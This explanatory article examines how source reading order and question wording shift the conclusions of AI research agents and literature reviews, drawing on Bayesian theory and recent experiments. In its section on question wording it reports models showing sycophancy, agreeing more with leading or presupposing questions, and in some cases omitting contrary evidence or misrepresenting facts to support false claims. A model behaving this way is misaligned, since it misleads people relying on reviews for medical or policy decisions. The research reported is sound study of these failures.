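# Source Order and Framing Effects in AI Literature Reviews

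## What an AI literature review does and where order and framing enter

An AI literature review is a report in which a language model answers a research question using sources it has found and read. People use such reviews to learn what researchers know about a medical treatment, a policy or a technical method without reading dozens of papers themselves. The conclusion should follow from the evidence in those papers, but it can also shift with the order in which the model reads them and with the wording of the question and of the findings.

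The evidence set is the collection of sources available to a reader, regardless of reading order. An order effect is a change in the conclusion when the same evidence set is read in a different order. It is called a primacy effect if earlier sources get more weight and a recency effect if later ones do. A framing effect is a change in the conclusion when the same question or finding is worded differently.

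### Language models and research agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The model writes its answer one small piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can produce different answers. Apart from what it absorbed in training, the model can use only what is in its context window, the limited stretch of text that holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Because this text is a sequence, any papers included in it must appear in some order.

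A model has no knowledge of papers published after its training, and it recalls earlier ones unreliably. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (Pykälä and Kaski, 2026) divides it into three parts. The system retrieves material from outside sources, adds the most relevant of it to the question, and generates an answer using the question, the added material, and what the model learned in training. The simplest version searches once and answers once.

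A research agent is a language model that runs its own searches, opens sources and writes a conclusion from them. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe an agent as needing at least three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of entries, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. A fetch returns the contents of one page. The agents in *OpenResearcher* (2026) can also find a particular passage inside an open page. Commercial and open systems differ in speed and citation style, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) they increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and finally synthesizing.

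Web pages are usually too long to keep whole, so in the update step the agent compresses what it has read into notes and revises its view of which findings have support before choosing the next query. What it read first therefore affects what it looks for next. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, measured how much randomness at different steps changes the final answer. They ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions, allowing random choice at some steps and making the model take its most probable wording at the others. When the randomness came at the first step, two runs ended with different answers a little over half the time, averaged across the experiment's settings. When it came at the third step, they differed about a third of the time. The experiment varied randomness, not source order, but an early source could influence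 the result in the same way.

Two settings are common. In active search, an agent must search for sources and choose which to open. With supplied evidence, someone places all the sources in the model's context window at once. Order can affect how the model weighs the sources in either setting, but in active search it can also affect which sources the model reads.

### Systematic and narrative reviews

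Researchers had strict methods for reviewing evidence long before they had language models. *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), the opening chapter of the handbook of the health research organisation Cochrane, defines a systematic review as one that answers a specific question by gathering the evidence that fits criteria set in advance, using methods written down beforehand in a protocol. The protocol specifies details such as which patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes count. A full review often takes more than two years after the protocol appears.

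Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of two or more separate studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues write in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that it can improve precision and settle disputes between conflicting studies, but can also seriously mislead, for instance when the studies themselves are biased. The weighted average it produces is the same whatever order the studies are entered in.

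*How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* describes a narrative review as an expert's subjective overview of selected literature, with no prespecified or documented selection criteria. Cochrane's *Defining the criteria for including studies* (2024) also identifies prespecified criteria as one of the features that distinguish systematic reviews from narrative ones.

A research agent given a one-line question works much more like a narrative reviewer than a systematic one, although its long list of citations can make the result look systematic. It decides what counts as relevant as it reads, and it decides when it has read enough. If the person running it supplies a protocol, its work is more comparable to a systematic review. Academics seem wary of handing over the whole job. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues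 (2025) interviewed eight researchers who use language models in their writing. The interviewees used the models to orient themselves in a field and organise material, but did not trust them to produce a literature review alone, and checked citations by hand.

### One question through the steps

Suppose an office manager asks a research agent whether standing desks reduce back pain. Suppose also that the web holds five relevant sources: a small trial in which pain eased, a press release about that trial, a news story about it, a larger trial that found no difference, and a desk maker's sales page. (The trials are invented.)

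The wording of a question can affect a review before the first search. "Why are standing desks good for back pain?" assumes a benefit that "Do standing desks reduce back pain?" leaves open, so an agent given the first question may search for benefits and mechanisms. The question also stays in the context window, where its wording can influence the model again when it writes the conclusion.

The search engine then returns a ranked list of results, and the ranking need not follow the quality of the studies. The press release might rank first because many sites link to it, while the larger trial ranks seventh. Searching again does not necessarily fix this, because an agent that rephrases its query keeps getting many of the same pages. *ITER* (2026) analyzes 26,482 recorded agent runs in which each search returned ten results. All ten were new at the first search, but on average 7.6 were new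 at the second and only 3.9 from the eighth onward.

The agent chooses what to open from the list, based on little more than titles and snippets. If it opens the top three results and stops, the larger trial lower in the list never enters its context window. Yu and colleagues examined records of working agents and found that some relied on snippets without opening the pages, and some stopped before collecting the evidence the task needed.

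Even if the agent opens all five sources, their texts or the notes on them appear in the context in some order. An order effect in the strict sense can occur here, when both trials are in the context and the answer depends on which came first. Yu and colleagues checked finished reports for several failures, including one where the agent leaves a conflict between sources unresolved and relies on those it encountered early or prominently. A language model acting as judge found this failure in 10 of 100 reports from one agent system and 23 of 100 from another. These counts are suggestive at best, because the category also covers agents that overlooked a contradiction, and nobody reran the tasks with the sources in a different order.

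Three of the five sources describe the same small trial. An agent that counts pages will find three in favour and one against, even before it counts the sales page. This is double counting, which means treating several reports of one underlying study or source as independent evidence. It can combine with order effects, since the three reports may well appear together near the top of the list.

Last, sources can word the same result differently. Suppose pain eased in 60 of the 100 workers in the small trial. The press release can state that most workers found relief, and a sceptical columnist can state that 40 in 100 got none. Both are accurate. An agent shows a framing effect if its conclusion depends on which version it read.

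### The classic experiments on people

In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch tested the effect of order on a very small set of evidence, six words describing a person. A group of 34 people heard the words read aloud in the order intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. A separate group of 24 heard them in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person whose shortcomings did not overshadow his merits, while most of the second described someone whose difficulties hampered his abilities. Order also affected how people understood the middle words. "Impulsive" tended to sound good after "intelligent" and bad after "envious". Another group of 24 heard the list in both orders, one after the other, and 14 of them reported that their impression had changed. Some of the other ten explained that they had waited for the end of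 the list before forming a view.

Asch concluded that the first words set a direction and that people fit the later words to it. This is a stronger claim than saying people give more weight to whatever comes first, because it means early evidence can change how a reader understands later evidence. The effect may be modest, since the replication record in FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality* includes a later study that found only a small primacy effect.

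Order effects in language models can differ from those in people and can depend on how the task is set up. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, gave three models, all long since superseded, 200 pairs of job candidates with identical traits in different orders. When asked to choose between the two candidates, GPT-4o picked the one whose good traits came first 65.5% of the time (a primacy effect), Gemini 1.5 Flash split evenly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to choose. When the models rated each candidate separately, GPT-4o and Claude usually gave equal scores. Where scores differed, all three models more often favoured the candidate whose good traits came last (a recency effect).

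The standard demonstration of framing is a question about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the certain option. Both groups were offered the same programmes, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and the expected number of survivors is 200 under either programme.

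However, the students were stating a preference, and a literature review mostly reports facts. The result therefore applies most directly to reviews that end in a recommendation. Separate experiments are needed to test whether wording also changes an agent's estimate of a fact.

### Order effects, different sources and chance

If someone runs the standing-desk question twice and gets two different answers, an order effect is one of three possible explanations. The other two are hard to tell apart from it in ordinary use.

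| Why two runs disagree | Sources read | Reading order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order effect | Same | Different |
| Difference in the sources found | Different | Usually different too |
| Random variation | Same | Same |

Two runs of the same question commonly rest on largely different evidence. Pykälä and Kaski sent one open-ended question about cybersecurity to Google's research agent ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of web addresses cited in both by the number cited in either. The median overlap was just over 0.01, which means one or two shared addresses between reports that each cite about 79. This figure is probably near the low end, because they tested one system with one broad question and counted only exact address matches. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) gives average overlaps of 0.32 to 0.43 for AI search engines that answered identical queries at about the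 same time.

AI agents' conclusions vary randomly even when the evidence is fixed. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents reached yes-or-no conclusions from simulated data, and two runs on identical data disagreed 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model. The agents were analyzing data rather than reading literature, but they had nothing to search for, so different sources cannot explain the disagreement.

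When an AI system does its own searching, the causes of differences between its answers are hard to separate. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions that call for a list. Two answers to the same prompt put a different item first 32% of the time. Some ChatGPT answers disagreed even when they shared both their search query and their cited sites, though the visible queries and citations don't show everything the system read. Zhai and colleagues tested an agent built on a 2025 model on 20 harder research questions, and two runs gave different answers 62% of the time. A single pair of conflicting reviews is therefore very weak evidence of an order effect. Measuring how much disagreement chance alone produces requires repeated runs with nothing changed.

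Experimenters can remove part of the problem by controlling the search tool. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an agent's first search returned the same ten saved articles for a given question whatever terms it used, and later searches returned nothing new. The experimenters shuffled the articles for each repetition but gave every model the same order, so neither the order nor the selection of search results could explain a difference between models. The agents still chose which of the ten articles to open, so two agents given the same list could read different articles.

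## When reading order should and should not change a conclusion

The order in which a reader encounters sources should not change the conclusion, because what it is reasonable to believe depends on the total evidence. Thomas Kelly (2008) calls this the Commutativity of Evidence Principle in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*. A meta-analysis meets this standard automatically, but a reader who revises an opinion source by source meets it only if each revision has the right form. Philosophers have also described cases in which order seems to matter legitimately, and an unjustified order effect in a review might be mistaken for one of these.

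### Why Bayesian conditioning ignores order

Bayesian conditioning is the standard rule for revising a probability after learning a finding. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is a multiplication:

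new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose five independent studies have likelihood ratios of 4, 3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the reader starts at even odds. The final odds are 1 × 4 × 3 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.5, a probability of 33%. The reading order can greatly change the reader's estimate along the way, but all 120 possible orders end at 33% because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

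| Studies read so far | Order 4, 3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | Order 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 3, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 80% | 20% |
| Two | 92% | 8% |
| Three | 86% | 4% |
| Four | 67% | 11% |
| Five | 33% | 33% |

After two studies the readers are 84 points apart, and neither has made a mistake. They have read different studies.

Reading order should not change the conclusion even when sources are not independent, though independence makes the arithmetic easier. For example, the press release only repeats the result of the small standing-desk trial. If a reader who starts with the trial multiplies the odds by 4, they should then multiply by 1 for the press release, because it adds nothing. A reader who starts with the press release should multiply by 4 for it and by 1 for the trial, assuming the trial holds no further detail. Both readers multiply the odds by 4 in total, as long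 as they judge each source in light of what they have already read.

A reader can also weigh evidence badly without being sensitive to order. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people estimate an AI system's accuracy as they watched it succeed and fail. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but at about half the Bayesian rate. A similarly cautious reader might take the square root of every likelihood ratio in the example, and would then end at 41% instead of 33%, whatever the order.

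### Order that carries information

The order of sources is sometimes evidence itself. If a series of treatment guidelines has no dates but is in chronological order, the order is the only clue to which guideline is current, and shuffling them destroys that information. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) require invariance only across "task-preserving" orderings, which leave everything relevant to the answer unchanged.

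Reading order should not change a conclusion when the sources already contain the information that the order would provide. A correction notice should change how a reader interprets the original article, but if the notice identifies that article, it should have the same effect whether the reader sees it before or after. Similarly, if every source is dated, the reading order adds no information, and a conclusion that still changes when the sources are shuffled shows an ordinary order effect.

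A relevance ranking is a harder case because the top result probably matches the query better than the twentieth, which gives an agent that sees only titles some reason to favour it. That reason weakens once the agent has read both documents and can judge their relevance directly. A high rank is also little evidence that a study's finding is true. Chlon and colleagues allow for rankings by shuffling results within bands, so that highly ranked results stay near the top. An experimenter could also print each source's original rank beside it and then shuffle the whole list.

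### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey conditioning

Conditioning assumes that the reader is certain of the finding. A reader may not be, for instance when a trial report survives only as a bad scan. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in the 1960s. The reader gives the uncertain finding E a new probability and leaves alone the probability of the claim given E and given its absence:

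new P(claim) = new P(E) × P(claim | E) + new P(not E) × P(claim | not E)

Suppose a reader thinks the claim about standing desks is 60% probable if the trial found less pain and 30% probable if it did not. The reader starts with a 50% chance that the trial found less pain, which puts the claim at 45%. A half-legible abstract raises that chance to 80%, and the claim rises to 54%. A smudged results table then brings the chance back down to 50%, and the claim returns to 45%. If the reader instead sets the chance to 50% first and 80% second, the first update changes nothing and the claim ends at 54%.

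Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* reports that Rudolf Carnap identified the mistake in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The 50% that followed the results table also reflected the abstract, so it does not measure what the table contributed. Hartry Field worked out the right measure in 1978, based on the ratio of new odds to old odds. The abstract multiplied the odds on E by 4, from 1 to 4, and the table multiplied them by 1/4, back to 1. If the table comes first with the same factor of 1/4, the odds go from 1 to 1/4 and then back to 1, and the claim ends at 45% in both orders.

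The ratio has to be an odds ratio. Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's method by using ratios of probabilities, but Wagner shows that this can produce an impossible probability partway through the calculation. In the scan example, applying the table's ratios first would give a 125% chance that the trial found no improvement. Wagner also proved that, under mild conditions, two revisions give the same result in either order only if their odds ratios match.

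In 1980, Daniel Garber objected that, on Field's account, a reader who glanced repeatedly at one smudge would become nearly certain, because each glance would multiply the odds by the same factor. The objection works if the factor measures the effect of a physical stimulus, as Field proposed. Wagner keeps the mathematics but drops that interpretation. If the factor measures what the reader newly learns, a second glance at the same smudge should have a factor close to 1.

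Marc Lange defended Jeffrey's rule differently in 2000, arguing that swapping the numbers does not swap the experiences behind them. A table that leaves an undecided reader at 50% is a different experience from one that pulls a confident reader down from 80%, so the two sequences do not contain the same evidence. Cassell (2019) replies in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* that this fails as a general defence, because either the rule's inputs do not commute or the rule commutes the wrong kind of input, and both are defects.

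None of this justifies a review that changes when the same documents are read in a different order. Field and Wagner remove the order dependence, and Lange defends it only where different orders represent different evidence. An agent can repeat the mistake Carnap found if it records its confidence after reading each source and later treats those figures as the weight of each source.

### Early evidence and rival explanations

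Kelly starts from an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), in which people with opposite views on whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of studies and moved further apart. One possible explanation is that each side dismissed whatever contradicted it. Kelly shows why that would be unreasonable. Someone who consults two equally reliable authorities, and dismisses the second for contradicting the first, ends up with a view that depends on which one they consulted first, even if they chose the order only because one office was closer.

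Kelly interprets the results differently, because people in such experiments study unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a believer in deterrence accepts deterrence as the explanation and looks no further, while a doubter looks for another cause and may find a good one. Kelly also argues that how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations the reader knows of, so a doubter who has found a serious rival should raise their confidence in deterrence by less.

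Reading order can therefore matter indirectly. An agent that reads the small positive trial first may look for a reason why the larger trial found nothing, and discover that most of its workers never raised their desks. An agent that reads the larger trial first may look harder at the small one and notice that it had no control group. Both agents have read the same data but found different explanations for it. Kelly counts those explanations as evidence in a broad sense, so the two agents end up with different total evidence. This is consistent with the principle that order should make no difference when the total evidence is the same.

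Kelly's argument excuses less than it first appears to. The rival explanation has to be a good one, not an implausible story invented to save an early opinion. The argument also doesn't justify discounting a study merely because it conflicts with an earlier one. Lord, Ross and Lepper suggested that some discounting is fair when the earlier belief is well supported, but Kelly rejects this because it would again make the answer depend on which studies came first. He also holds that people who know about the mechanism should be less confident in the beliefs it has probably favoured. This applies to anyone who commissions an AI review and knows about order effects.

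One can also check the excuse by giving each agent the other's list of explanations and asking again. If their conclusions now agree, they had differed because the agents were considering different explanations. If their conclusions still differ, the agents are weighing the same broad evidence differently.

### Searching in response to early findings

An agent that runs its own searches has another reason to be sensitive to order, because what it has found should affect what it looks for next. If the first trial suggests that standing desks help only people who already have back pain, it makes sense to search next for trials in that group.

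Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured how much it helps to choose the experiment expected to be most informative. Each task had a biological hypothesis, such as whether a drug raises the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line, and 16 experiments with hidden results. Their system estimated how much each result would reduce its uncertainty, then revealed the one with the largest expected reduction. An even choice between two answers has one bit of uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way removed 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. The system also needed roughly 30–40% fewer experiments than random selection to reach a given level of belief in the right answer.

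Forcing every run through a fixed list of queries would give up that advantage. But this argument justifies different conclusions only when the runs have read different sources. If each agent is given all the sources from both runs, their conclusions should agree. The argument also doesn't justify searching only where support is likely, or stopping while the results look favourable. In the five-study example, 92% is correct for the two favourable studies but describes all five very poorly.

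### The belief-adjustment model

People who revise an opinion step by step often come closer to averaging than to multiplying. *The commutativity of evidence* argues that when peers disagree, moving towards each one's view in turn makes the result depend on whom one meets first. Suppose someone starts at 50% confidence and always moves halfway towards a peer's view. Meeting a peer at 90% and then one at 10% takes them to 70% and then 40%. In the reverse order, they move to 30% and then 60%.

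In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn gave a general account of such revisions, the belief-adjustment model:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the reader's opinion after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is the strength the reader assigns to that item. R is the reference point that the strength is compared with, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. When the reader judges whether each item counts for or against a claim, R is 0 and the strength runs from −1 to +1. The weight is then α × Sₖ₋₁ for a negative item and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for a positive one, where α and β are the reader's sensitivity to negative and positive items.

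Ibrahim and Shehata describe a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. The stronger the current belief, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it.

Take a starting opinion of 0.5, one item of strength +0.6 and one of −0.6, with α and β both equal to 1.

- Positive item first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, then 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32.
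- Negative item first: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20, then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68.

The first step in each line matches that of a Bayesian reader with a likelihood ratio of 4 or 1/4. The Bayesian reader would then return to 0.50, but the person in the model overshoots because the bad news lowers the opinion more after the good news has raised it. The later item has more influence in both orders, which is a recency effect. With these sensitivities, the gap of 0.36 is the product of the two strengths and does not depend on the starting opinion, so stronger conflicting items produce larger order effects.

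*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions and found recency effects when the evidence conflicted. The effects were larger when the items were further apart, and some still occurred after participants were trained in the task. If both items are positive, the arithmetic gives the same result in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) also notes that the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points in one direction.

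The model predicts primacy in other conditions. People who see a short series of simple items and give an opinion only at the end tend to start from the first item and make one adjustment for the rest. In a long series, people become less sensitive with each item. If α and β fell to a third of their value by the second item, the example would end at 0.64 with the positive item first and 0.36 with the negative item first, so the earlier item would have more influence. The model predicts recency when people state an opinion after each item in a short series, or when the items are complex. An agent that rewrites its notes after every page works more like those people, though Hogarth and Einhorn built their model for humans.

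### How language models compare with the standard

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reported that leading models of the time failed a condition that any order-invariant predictor must satisfy. Roughly, a model's average prediction should not drift when it first fills in some missing observations. Chlon and colleagues accept that models break strict invariance and ask how much error this adds. They prove that the expected error from reading in one arbitrary order equals the error that remains after averaging predictions over all orders, plus an extra amount from relying on a single order. If a model gives 30% in one order and 70% in the other when the right answer is 50%, averaging removes the whole error, about 0.13 bits per prediction.

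Two Qwen2.5 models predicted the next symbol in a random sequence after seeing 256 symbols, and fell short of exact Bayesian prediction by 0.011 to 0.039 bits. But random symbols contain no arguments and do not contradict each other, so the result is weak evidence about how models handle conflicting papers.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied something nearer to a disagreement. They recorded how probable a model found each candidate answer to a problem, then showed it a message from a user or a software tool proposing one of them, and recorded the probabilities again. Across more than ten million trials with twelve models, they fitted a law that for a question with two answers comes to this:

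new odds = (old odds)ᶜ × strength of the message

The exponent c is the weight a model gives to its opinion from before the message arrived. A Bayesian reader has c = 1. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, c was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all nine gave that opinion less weight than a Bayesian reader would.

That discount is why two messages do not commute. When another message arrives, the old odds already contain the earlier message, and the exponent shrinks it along with everything else:

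final odds = (starting odds)^(c²) × (strength of earlier message)ᶜ × strength of later message

With c = 0.4 and even starting odds, a message of strength 4 followed by one of strength 1/4 leaves the model at 30%, while the reverse order leaves it at 70%. A Bayesian reader ends at 50% in either order. If the same law held for all five invented studies, the model would finish at 14% with the opposing studies last and at 83% with the supporting studies last, whereas the correct answer is 33%.

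Kawada and Kellis tested the two-message prediction on 300 arithmetic problems per model, giving the messages singly and in both orders. The opinion produced by the earlier message explained 39% to 74% of the variation in the later message's effect, while the opinion before any message explained at most 5%. Later messages counted for more, as predicted, but the order effect was generally weaker than the fitted exponents imply. For messages of strengths 4 and 1/4, the measured effects imply that the two orders would give about 47% and 53% in the least sensitive model, and about 35% and 65% in the most sensitive. The law also wrongly predicts that an exact repeat of a message has the same effect as a new one. Repeats had little effect on the models, as would be true of a sensible reader.

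These were open-weight models, and the messages proposed answers to sums. A research paper gives reasons and data that a model can examine, so the exponents should not be applied unchanged to literature reviews. The mechanism does carry over, since any reader that discounts its accumulated opinion at each step will favour the sources it read most recently.

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared language models with a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that estimates an unknown curve from a few points and quantifies the uncertainty everywhere else. If its settings stay fixed, its final estimate depends only on which points it has, not the order in which they arrive. The language models and the Gaussian process received the same points, with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order. The Gaussian process became steadily more certain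 and always finished in the same state. The language models' confidence dipped and then recovered, with the dip coming earlier when the informative points came first, and their final state could differ with the order.

More data can only narrow the set of curves that pass exactly through all the points, so the dip came from how the models revised their estimates. In further runs, Lei and Cooper added one contradictory point, and the models recovered least when it came late and few good points followed. The models, which included GPT-4o, had to answer without reasoning step by step, which probably matters. When Igoe and colleagues tested models on biological findings, switching on written reasoning shifted two smaller models away from favouring the first position. Among the newer models they tested, GPT-5.6-sol showed no measurable preference for a finding placed first among ten, and Claude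 Opus 5 favoured later positions by less than two percentage points at even odds. The other nine findings were neutral filler, so the test was easier than reviewing a literature whose studies disagree.

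## Wording the research question

The wording of a question can affect an agent's conclusion by changing the search query, presupposing an answer, or signaling what the user wants to hear. A changed query leads the agent to different sources, while a presupposition or signal can change the conclusion even when the agent reads the same papers. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that leading questions were common in real conversations where people asked chatbots about treatments.

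### Queries, presuppositions and signals

An agent usually builds its first query from the user's words, so the leading question about standing desks can become a search for "standing desk benefits back pain". That query matches the desk maker's sales page better than the trial that found no difference. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which even smaller changes, such as redundant phrasing and shifts in formality, considerably affected what a system retrieved.

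A question presupposes a claim when it takes the claim for granted. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, worded each of about 13,000 claims in five ways, from a neutral request to a demand for a confirming report. The models had no documents and answered from what they had learned in training. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on:

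| Wording | Accuracy on false claims | Accuracy on true claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral request to verify the claim | 84% | 80% |
| Mild ("It has come to my attention that...") | 79% | 84% |
| Firm ("It is widely accepted that...") | 76% | 86% |
| Request for an article confirming the claim | 70% | 89% |
| Demand for a report confirming the claim | 59% | 91% |

The model agreed more as the presupposition grew stronger, whether or not the claim was true. This barely shows in average accuracy, which fell by only one point between the neutral and firm wordings because gains on true claims offset losses on false ones. The drop from 84% to 76% is probably the best guide for research questions, since a model that writes a confirming report when asked to may simply be following instructions.

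Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which two open models supported false claims. In 43% of them, the models selected supporting information, omitted contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In a literature review, that could produce a well-cited but one-sided summary.

Removing a presupposition before asking the question is safer than telling the agent to challenge false ones, because models have often been bad at this. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), no leading model of the time corrected more than 30% of the false presuppositions in patients' questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) warns that checking presuppositions poorly makes general question answering worse.

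Even a plain yes-or-no question leans one way, because it has to name one of the possible answers. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean et al., 2026) gave nine open models short legal, medical and financial cases with four possible answers. The models chose correctly 55–62% of the time when the question was neutral, 70–90% when it named the right answer, and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. The models were small and medium-sized and had to answer in a few words without reasoning, so the effect may be smaller in a current research agent.

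The signalling route depends on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. When the user first stated a choice, such as "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models.

Many newer models resist an obvious request for confirmation but not a gentler one. Compared with a plain question, Claude Fable 5's agreement rate was 32 points lower when the sentence ended in "right?" and 14 points higher when it ended in "maybe?". Parikh's questions came with no evidence, so the results don't show how much such wording would matter when a model also has many trial reports to read.

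### Opposite wordings with the same trials

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of a question changes a model's answer when the evidence stays the same. The study took treatments and conditions from 368 Cochrane reviews and gave language models the abstracts of the trials in each review, about five on average. It asked a positive and a negative version of each question, for example "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" and "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" There were 6,614 pairs, 5,888 in technical language and 726 in plain language. Eight models answered them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

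Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each answer by whether it implied that the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment compared with a placebo or standard care. Two answers counted as agreeing if they received the same label. As a baseline, Yun and colleagues asked the positive version twice and measured how often the two answers agreed.

| Questions | Agreement, same wording twice | Agreement, opposite wordings | Difference |
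| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Four-message conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |
| Technical language, compared with plain | 76.1% | 71.5% | 4.6 points |
| Plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 points |

The framing effect is small compared with ordinary variation. About 24 in 100 pairs disagreed when the wording stayed the same, compared with 28 when the wordings were opposite. Roughly six in seven of the disagreements between opposite wordings would therefore be expected without any change in wording. With so many pairs, however, the extra four per 100 are very unlikely to be due to chance.

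The single questions came in twelve types, half asking about matters such as safety, cost and scientific evidence, and half reporting the opinion of a relative, a doctor, an AI or another source. Framing lowered agreement for every type, with the largest drop between "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?". Yun and colleagues suggest that this question makes a model weigh the evidence itself, which leaves more room for framing. The wording may also contribute, since "how ineffective" presupposes that X fails, while "Does X not work for Y?" leaves that open.

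In the longer conversations, the user asked about effectiveness, reported a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked for confirmation, and then announced a decision. The gap between the framed pairs and the baseline generally widened as the conversation went on, except in GPT-5.1 and one of the medical models. Plain language did not significantly change the framing effect. But every model received the same abstracts, and Yun and colleagues note that plain questions might retrieve different documents in ordinary use.

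A reader would struggle to spot the framing effect from the references. Opposite wordings reduced the overlap between the trials cited in two answers by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the answers could cite nearly the same trials and still reach different conclusions. However, nobody systematically checked the judge's labels against human ones. Labelling errors would create disagreement in both conditions and could hide part of the effect.

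The wording of a question seems to affect the answer less when the evidence is clear. Amirshahi and colleagues put 27 health questions to GPT-4.1 in a neutral form, with a presupposition that matched the medical consensus, and with one that contradicted it.

| Document supplied | Matching presupposition | Neutral | Contradicting presupposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% correct | 89% correct | 67% correct |
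| One accurate document | 97% correct | 98% correct | 93% correct |
| One misleading document | 51% correct | 38% correct | 33% correct |

The gap between the two presuppositions was 26 points with no document, 4 with an accurate document and 18 with a misleading one. The no-document figures are rough because they come from only 27 questions, but the results suggest that wording matters most when sources are missing or misleading.

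### Three descriptions of the prior evidence

A user can also influence a conclusion by telling the agent what earlier research found. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) gave three agents simulated monthly investment returns and eight series that might predict them. The agents had to build a forecasting model and conclude whether it would beat the historical average. Each agent analysed the same 160 datasets under three sets of instructions that differed by one sentence. The optimistic version stated that prior research indicated a genuine signal, the sceptical version stated that timing was very unlikely to work, and the neutral version included neither claim.

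| Agent's model | Positive conclusions, sceptical | Neutral | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The differences between instructions are far larger than random variation would produce. Opus must have changed its conclusion on at least 29% of the datasets between the sceptical and optimistic instructions, compared with 12% disagreement between repeated runs with the same instructions on other datasets. Random changes would also go in both directions and mostly cancel out. Some of Terra's forecasts exploited accidental repetitions in the simulated data, but when Liu recoded those runs in the way least favourable to the effect, Terra's difference shrank from 53 points to 42.

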